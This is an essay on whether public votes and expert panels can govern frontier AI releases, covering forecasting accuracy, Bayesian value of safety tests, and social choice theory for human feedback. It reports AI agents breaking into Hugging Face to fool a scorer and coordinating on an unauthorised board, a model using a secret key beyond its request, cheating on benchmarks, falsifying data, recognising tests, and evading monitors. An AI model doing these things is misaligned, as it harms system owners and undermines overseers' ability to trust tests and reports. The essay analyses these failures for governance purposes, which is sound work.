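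The mathematician Abigail Thompson considers this a misuse of mathematics. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson 2014) shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She considers the corrected theorem trivial. It draws groups from an unlimited supply of copies of each agent. If there are six kinds of agent, a random group of fifty will almost certainly include all six. But the best fifty out of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best agent, which perform no better than one copy. An employer who picked the best fifty from a pool of real applicants would instead get fifty different people. The theorem's assumptions already guarantee that all six kinds together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, so a random group that includes all six must do better.

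Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that her mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but finds that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

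Even if the theorem were sound, it would not support a public vote on whether to release a model. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that a choice between two options cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the options are to release or to withhold, and withholding is correct. The theorem assumes that somebody can improve on releasing, which here means switching to withholding. It also assumes that nobody switches to a worse option, so this person would never abandon withholding. This person therefore always finds the correct answer, but the theorem assumes that no such person exists.

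Landemore's argument is also difficult to apply to AI safety because it assumes that people can judge any proposed solution accurately and easily. The deputies recognise that Caen is better as soon as somebody mentions it, but nobody has an equally easy way to recognise a safe model. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the theorem also requires everyone to rank the solutions in the same way, but voters who disagree about how much risk is acceptable would rank them differently. Landemore says that her argument is purely a priori, and that applying it to real democracies would require showing that its assumptions hold there.

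Her argument seems more useful for finding dangers than for approving releases. A nurse, a power-station engineer and a fraud investigator might each think of a misuse that AI researchers had missed, and testers could often check whether it works. But judging from test results whether a model is misaligned is more like a hard technical problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises research suggesting that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity on such problems, while diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity. *The more the merrier?* adds that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate.

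### How accurate are the experts on AI?

The earlier examples assumed that the nine experts were right 70% of the time. Nobody has measured how often real experts correctly judge a frontier model to be safe. The closest evidence is on how well they predict AI progress, and much of it comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists to estimate the probability of future developments. It also asks 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to represent the US population, but many of these participants had been especially engaged in previous research, so they may be better informed than most voters.

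Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel's conclusions could therefore depend heavily on who appoints it. The vast majority of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence, so a government that consulted those leaders would hear a different expert opinion from one that consulted LEAP.

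So far, the typical expert appears to have expected too little progress. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts what the best AI model would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. It concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The size of the error is uncertain because the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

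LEAP returned to the subject between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked about a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which expresses the difficulty of a software task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these results:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
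|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when a model succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left. Replacing the experts with the public would not have corrected the error, because the public expected slower progress than the experts did, though it was less confident that AI would do good.

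The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, expected that agreement in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These forecasts predict what the panel will believe, which may differ from what has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and the project's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers criticised how it had presented a question of this type.

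An older tournament, held in 2022, shows the same tendency. Participants forecast how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave the scores that models actually achieved probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

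Specialists and skilled forecasters did better than the public in these comparisons, but the results also suggest that experts tend to err in the same direction on AI. Adding more experts does little to correct a shared error. If experts underestimate what the next model can do, they may also underestimate the harm it could cause.

Forecasters who predict a test score eventually learn whether they were right, but people who decide whether to release AI models get much poorer feedback. If they withhold a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a disaster, and if they release it without incident, they may only have been lucky. A panel that approved ten models, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, would have about a 60% chance of seeing no disasters at all.

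## Why is an unsolved alignment problem hard to govern by vote?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Suppose voters approve a law that forbids them to enter a computer system without its owner's permission. Few people would object, and a panel of experts would probably choose the same rule. But several steps lie between the vote and what an agent does. Officials have to put the rule into legal language. A developer has to write it into its model constitution and train a model to follow it. Evaluators have to check whether the training worked, and the model then has to follow the rule in situations that nobody tested.

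Voters can remove officials who draft an AI rule badly, and courts can fine a developer that ignores it. But voters have no similar control over training, which may fail to produce an aligned system even if everyone does their best.

Even wording a rule for people to vote on is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released on 3 September, describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The user hadn't mentioned the key. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious misbehaviour, but a lawyer could argue about whether the request gave permission.

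Training can also teach a model to break the rule, if cheating earns it more reward. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened in 2026 during a training run that contributed to an internal OpenAI research model. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour, which nobody at OpenAI had chosen as an aim.

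Evaluators might catch the problem, but they can try only some of the situations a model will meet. OpenAI tested how Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, respond to several kinds of restriction when they run without the extra safeguards in its products. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI found these failure rates:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
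| Attacked an off-limits system planted as bait | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning, such as a denial of access | 64% | 19% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested whether Astra stays within its task, using difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A regulator would conclude that Astra obeys the voters' rule if it saw only the planted-bait result, and the opposite if it saw only AISI's. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

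### Aircraft and medicines

Most voters couldn't design an aircraft or a drug, yet they govern both fairly well by delegation. They elect legislatures, which set up regulators that require tests most specialists accept. To find out how much an aircraft's wing can bear, engineers load it until it breaks. Medical researchers give a new drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. When something goes wrong later, crash investigators publish their findings and doctors report side effects. A voter who knows no aerodynamics can still find out whether flying is becoming safer.

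Accepted tests sometimes miss serious flaws. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification, but two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes largely to a flight-control system that pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. After the crashes revealed what certification had missed, regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the system.

AI has no settled set of tests and no comparable record. METR (2026) had trouble measuring even what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, which is usually easier than measuring whether a model is aligned. METR tried to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time, but Sol often cheated. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR does not consider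 any of these figures robust. One reason, The Decoder reports, is that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

If a citizens' assembly had banned the release of any model above a risk threshold of 24 hours, releasing Sol would have been legal under METR's standard scoring but illegal under either alternative. The assembly could choose the threshold, but a technical decision about how to score cheating would have determined whether Sol could be released.

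METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Systematic logging and investigation would help with frequent failures that do limited damage, but much less with a catastrophe, which has no past cases to learn from.

A wing bends the same way whether or not engineers are watching. In medical trials, knowing which treatment they have received can change how patients feel, so researchers try to keep them from finding out. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, points out that safety tests for language models rest on an unstated assumption that behaviour under test is a reliable guide to behaviour in use. That assumption may be false if a model can tell it is being tested.

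### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that one new model in ten is misaligned. A test catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and 40 of those pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. So 40 of the 895 models that pass are misaligned. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

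$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.10\times0.40}{0.10\times0.40+0.90\times0.95}\approx 4.5\%$$

Passing the test cuts the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 4.5%. But suppose many misaligned models recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, so that it catches only 10% of them. Ninety misaligned models then pass along with the 855 sound ones. A model that passes still has a 9.5% chance of being misaligned, which makes the test almost worthless. If the test caught only 5% of misaligned models, the same share as it flags among sound ones, passing would leave the chance at 10%.

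The public would see no sign that the test was getting worse. The share of models that pass would rise from 89.5% to 94.5%, which looks like progress. Scores would rise if alignment were improving, but also if models were getting better at recognising tests.

Nobody knows the catch rate of a real test, because measuring it would require models known to be misaligned. Researchers can train models to misbehave on purpose, but those may be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident. If three independent tests each had a 60% catch rate, passing all three would lower the chance that a model is misaligned to about 0.8%. But a model that recognises one test may recognise the others, so the tests may not be independent.

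The starting figure of 10% is also an assumption. A voter who thinks that 1% of new models are misaligned would put the chance that this model is misaligned at 0.4% after it passes the better test. A voter who starts at 50% would put it at about 30%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but they would probably vote differently on release.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and others from real use. The researchers asked each model which records came from tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the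 three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The study measured this ability only when models were asked, so it doesn't show how often they try to identify tests unprompted, or whether doing so changes their behaviour.

There is some evidence that AI models can tell when they are being tested, and that at least some behave differently when they think they are. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at the high setting. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies that link voiced awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In other experiments,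 altering the internal signals that represent awareness changed how often a model complied with harmful requests.

Apollo's own results show how hard this makes it to interpret a score. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, because Astra so often voiced awareness that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case, documented by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

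Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI does not yet know how much this affected the results. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their assigned tasks.

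One response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI coding agents and had both Sol and Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when tasks were excluded because either model's output showed awareness of a test. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, though the models may have recognised some tests without showing it in their output. It is weaker evidence that Astra is safe enough, since OpenAI says internal use differs from external use.

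After a model's release, developers can also have another model read its chain of thought and actions and flag misbehaviour. This works only if those records reveal the misbehaviour, a property that OpenAI calls monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than Sol but less monitorable. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI expects that if monitorability declines similarly in future models, the company will soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Gizmodo quotes Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

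For someone deciding about release, this combination is uncomfortable. Astra's test results improved while the best means of checking them got worse.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, but the check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the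 test.

OpenAI did not want the agents to attack another company, and no plausible electorate would have wanted it either. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, while some declined because they considered it wrong. The rule against breaking into other people's computers was clear enough, but training had not made the agents follow it.

Still, part of the failure was ordinary bad management, which a law could address. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to this internal test. When it later measured the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test, it found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also did not run its monitors on the test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day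 before the break-in. A legislature could require both precautions without solving the alignment problem.

One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The public knew even less, and a public vote on releases would not have considered the model that the main attack's agents ran on, because it was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

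METR's investigation gave outsiders an unusually detailed account, but it lacked the independence of a crash inquiry, whose investigators in most countries have legal powers and do not depend on companies' goodwill. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

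### When the next election is too late

Dahl's hope that voters will learn from their mistakes is reasonable when the damage is limited and there is time to notice it, as with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI published an account, strengthened its controls and paused some of its training, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If agents had shut down a hospital network, voters could later have punished those responsible but could not have brought back any patients who died. If a dangerous model had copied itself to thousands of computers, or thieves had copied it there, a new government might be unable to find every copy.

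Speed is another difficulty. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. An elected legislature could hardly have debated the matter in that time, though its role in emergencies is to make rules in advance for officials to apply.

Rules about AI go out of date quickly. METR published its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI released Astra ten weeks later. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework, and it differed from Sol in alignment scores and monitorability. If a citizens' assembly had begun hearing evidence about Sol in July and reported in October, its report would have been about the previous model.

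The tests for alignment change too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model that could work on a task for a long time, and found new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. A law that listed specific tests would have required only the old ones. This is a reason for voters to set the aim, such as keeping agents out of systems they have no permission to enter, and let a regulator update the tests. But the regulator would then have considerable power that voters could not easily check.

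### Failures that training can already reduce

The technical part of alignment is unsolved, but developers can make some progress on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems for which tests already existed, including deception, bias, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

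The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced human researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one every time. The agents had an advantage in that comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

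These results weaken the claim that a vote cannot influence what a model learns in training. If the public identified a harm and researchers could measure it well, developers might be able to reduce it within days. This also seems to apply to larger models. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures.

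The condition that researchers can measure the harm is important, though. Chen and colleagues distinguish these failures from tasks that people find hard to supervise, where mistakes in human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. They do not claim to have shown that a model is aligned overall. Their study also measures success by test scores, so a model that recognised the tests could score higher without behaving better in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size, so this may matter less for small models. The automated researchers also had to be monitored. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which in some cases meant resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

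### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

None of this is a reason to prefer a company board or a minister to the public. Directors cannot make training work by voting for it, and a minister has the same test results as everyone else. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what its agents were doing in early July. If nobody can tell whether a model is aligned, that counts against a confident decision to release it, whoever makes it.

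A defender of expert rule could argue that some people are less ignorant than others. OpenAI's staff can read a model's reasoning, repeat a test that looks wrong and stop a training run within minutes, whereas METR's researchers needed an invitation. This is a strong reason to leave daily operations to people inside the company, provided that somebody outside can require them to share what they find. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Despite the decline in monitorability, OpenAI's alignment results made it confident enough to release Astra. It says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit, but as Gizmodo points out, it doesn't explain how it would set that limit. Measuring the decline takes technical knowledge, but how much decline other people should have to live with is largely a value judgement, and the company making that judgement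 earns money from the release.

What the public can decide is who bears the burden of proof, meaning what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One law might allow a release unless critics show that the model is more likely than not to be misaligned. Another might forbid it unless the developer shows that the chance of misalignment is below 1%. The earlier example, with one new model in ten misaligned, shows how much depends on this choice:

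| Test result | Chance of misalignment | If critics must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a test that catches 60% | 4.5% | release | withhold |
| Passes a test that catches 10% | 9.5% | release | withhold |
| Fails a test that catches 60% | 57% | withhold | withhold |
| Fails a test that catches 10% | 18% | release | withhold |

If critics must prove that a model is dangerous, a model that fails a weak test still goes on sale. The weak test benefits the developer, who has little reason to pay for a better one. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, a weak test keeps it off the market, which gives the developer a strong reason to improve the test. Voters can decide which of these incentives they prefer without understanding the tests.

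Safety-critical industries already have a way to place the burden of proof on the developer. They have long used the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also make safety cases, explaining why they think their systems are safe enough. OpenAI has adopted a small version of the principle for its own staff. After the most severe kind of alert, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, even if they don't know whether the model is misaligned.

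Putting the burden on developers has a drawback. In the example, even the better test leaves a 4.5% chance of misalignment. To get below 1% with a single test, it would have to catch more than 91% of misaligned models. If no such test exists, the law effectively bans new models, and people who would have benefited from them go without. Voters could choose a limit of 5% instead. The model would then be legal if the test catches 60% and illegal if it catches 10%, so the decision would again depend on a catch rate that nobody knows. Voters might also prefer to put the burden on critics, because voters want the products. The argument shows that a public is competent to make this choice, but it doesn't show that the public would choose caution.

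Assessors must also judge whether a developer has made its case, and they would have to rely on the same unreliable tests. The law would at least specify what they should do when they cannot agree. How to divide the work between the public and specialists is a separate problem.

The law would also have to cover models that have not been released. A law covering only public releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research. To cover such a model, a legislature would have to require a safety case before the developer trains the model or tests it with real tools, when there is even less evidence to support one.

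## Can conflicting values be combined into one set of instructions?

Voters who have to set a limit on risk, or agree on a constitution for an AI model, will want different things, and some procedure has to turn their preferences into one decision. Social choice theory studies such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as models and results about combining individual votes, preferences or judgements into collective ones. The field's most famous theorems show that every procedure has some defect when there are three or more options, but people often overstate what these theorems prove.

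### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose three equal blocs of voters have to decide what to do with a new model:

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | release | limited release | halt |
| Second choice | limited release | halt | release |
| Third choice | halt | release | limited release |

Bloc C's members could have a good reason for their ranking, even if it looks odd. They would prefer that nobody have the model, but if a few companies are going to have it, they want everyone to have it.

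Blocs A and C prefer release to limited release, A and B prefer limited release to a halt, and B and C prefer a halt to release. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each bloc's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet discovered this paradox.

A chair who knows the voters' rankings can decide the result by setting the order of votes. Suppose she holds a vote between two options, and then another between the winner and the remaining option. Whichever option she saves for the second vote will win. If she saves release, limited release beats halt and then loses to release. If she saves halt, release beats limited release and then loses to halt. If she saves limited release, halt beats release and then loses to limited release.

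Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for any change would stop the circling, but whichever option was the status quo would then win.

Cycles occur only when voters disagree in a particular pattern. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Real opinions aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to how often cycles happen.

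### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other procedure could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one collective ranking, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
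- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

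Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people (at least two), no rule meets all five conditions.

The usual response is to give up some independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, regard this as the general lesson of the theorem, and give an example with 23 voters that shows how much then depends on the choice of rule. If its three options are the ones above, the votes are:

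| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | release, limited release, halt |
| 4 | release, halt, limited release |
| 9 | limited release, halt, release |
| 4 | halt, release, limited release |
| 2 | halt, limited release, release |

Three respectable voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Halt wins with 25 points, against 24 for limited release and 20 for release. An instant run-off eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is halt, and release then beats limited release by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method compares the options two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle, and the method ignores the narrowest one, so limited release wins.

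The Borda count also shows what losing independence means. Suppose the nine voters who rank limited release first move release from last place to second. Halt drops from 25 points to 16 and falls well behind limited release, although no voter has changed their preference between those two.

Many combinations of rankings cause no difficulty, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every vote goes wrong. It also applies to a board of directors ranking three options, so it doesn't favour expert rule. A chief executive who decides alone avoids it only by being a dictator, which the last condition rules out. The political scientist William Riker nevertheless took the theorem to prove that government by the will of the people is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information. Sen's reading seems better, because under Arrow's rules a voter who slightly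 prefers a halt counts the same as one who thinks release would kill her children.

### Reasons to vote dishonestly

Arrow assumed that the rule receives people's real preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that voters sometimes have a reason to misreport them. Their theorem covers any rule that picks exactly one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, accepts every possible combination of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, a voter can in some situations get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

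In the 23-voter example, halt wins the Borda count by one point. If one of the nine supporters of limited release falsely ranks halt last, halt loses a point and ties with limited release. If two of them do so, limited release wins.

The theorem doesn't show how often voters will do this, or that they will know enough about other people's votes to succeed. It also doesn't cover every kind of question. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving a 0 instead. If the developer takes the median, or middle rating, the result is 6 whether she gives a 3 or a 0. When people only want the result to be close to their own number, nobody can gain by misreporting their rating if the developer uses the median.

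### The discursive dilemma

A group can also contradict itself when its members are judging facts. Suppose a law allows release only if a safety test is valid and the model's score on it is high enough, and three panellists have to apply the law:

| | Is the test valid? | Is the score high enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Panellist 2 | yes | no | no |
| Panellist 3 | no | yes | no |
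| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each panellist has applied the law correctly to her own beliefs. Yet a majority thinks the test is valid, a majority thinks the score is high enough, and a majority votes against release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It first arose in law, as the doctrinal paradox. List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, points out that judgements can be inconsistent relative to an outside constraint such as a legal doctrine, which in this case is the release law.

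The panel could vote on the two premises and let the law determine the conclusion, in which case the model goes on sale. Or it could vote only on the conclusion, which blocks the model but leaves the panel without agreed reasons that a developer could answer or a court could review.

This choice also affects safety. Suppose each panellist has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all these judgements are independent. If the test is valid and the score is high enough, the panel correctly releases the model 61% of the time when it votes on the premises and 49% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. If the score is high enough but the test is invalid, the panel wrongly releases the model 17% of the time when it votes on the premises and 11% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. A legislature that cared most about avoiding dangerous releases could therefore have the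 panel vote on the conclusion and require each member to publish her reasons.

### Human ratings as a hidden election

Developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train models on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score u, and the standard method assumes that

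$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Training then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. This treats disagreement between raters as random error around one shared opinion.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when raters disagree, training a reward model on their preferences amounts to a Borda count. It ranks each answer by its win rate, which is how often raters prefer it, on average, to the other answers. When the model's scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the answers in order of their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

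Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise American school students about university. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain ten, including it would bring an average gain of 1.2 units per user. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even if no developer intends this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to determine which answer has the greatest average benefit. However, they warn that giving great weight to intense preferences could also be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme views would have the most influence.

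The way ratings are combined can also affect safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, but was useless at judging helpfulness. One trained on both kinds of rating did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment tested reward models rather than finished chatbots.

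### From impossibility to better rules

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to human feedback and concluded that no single voting rule can align AI systems with everyone through a democratic process. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Standard training already avoids Arrow's result by violating one of its conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does. The theorem implies that any rule a developer chooses will have some drawback, but she may still find one whose drawback people accept. Mishra's advice that developers publish their voting rules doesn't depend on the stronger claim. If the rules are unpublished, two companies with identical raters could produce different models without anyone knowing why.

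Conitzer and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same theory, arguing that developers should choose the rule deliberately. One of their proposals is to have several people rank the same answers and combine their rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. The public could then debate the rule.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent work, which has found further problems with the standard method and some remedies. One problem is that adding a near-copy of an answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of raters want a chatbot to refuse a request and 40% want it to help, so refusing wins. Then the developer adds a clumsier version of the helpful answer, which every rater likes less than the original. The original helpful answer still wins 40% of its comparisons with the refusal, but it also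 wins all of its comparisons with the clumsy copy, so it averages 70%. The refusal still averages 60%, so helping wins. Language models produce many such near-copies. One remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

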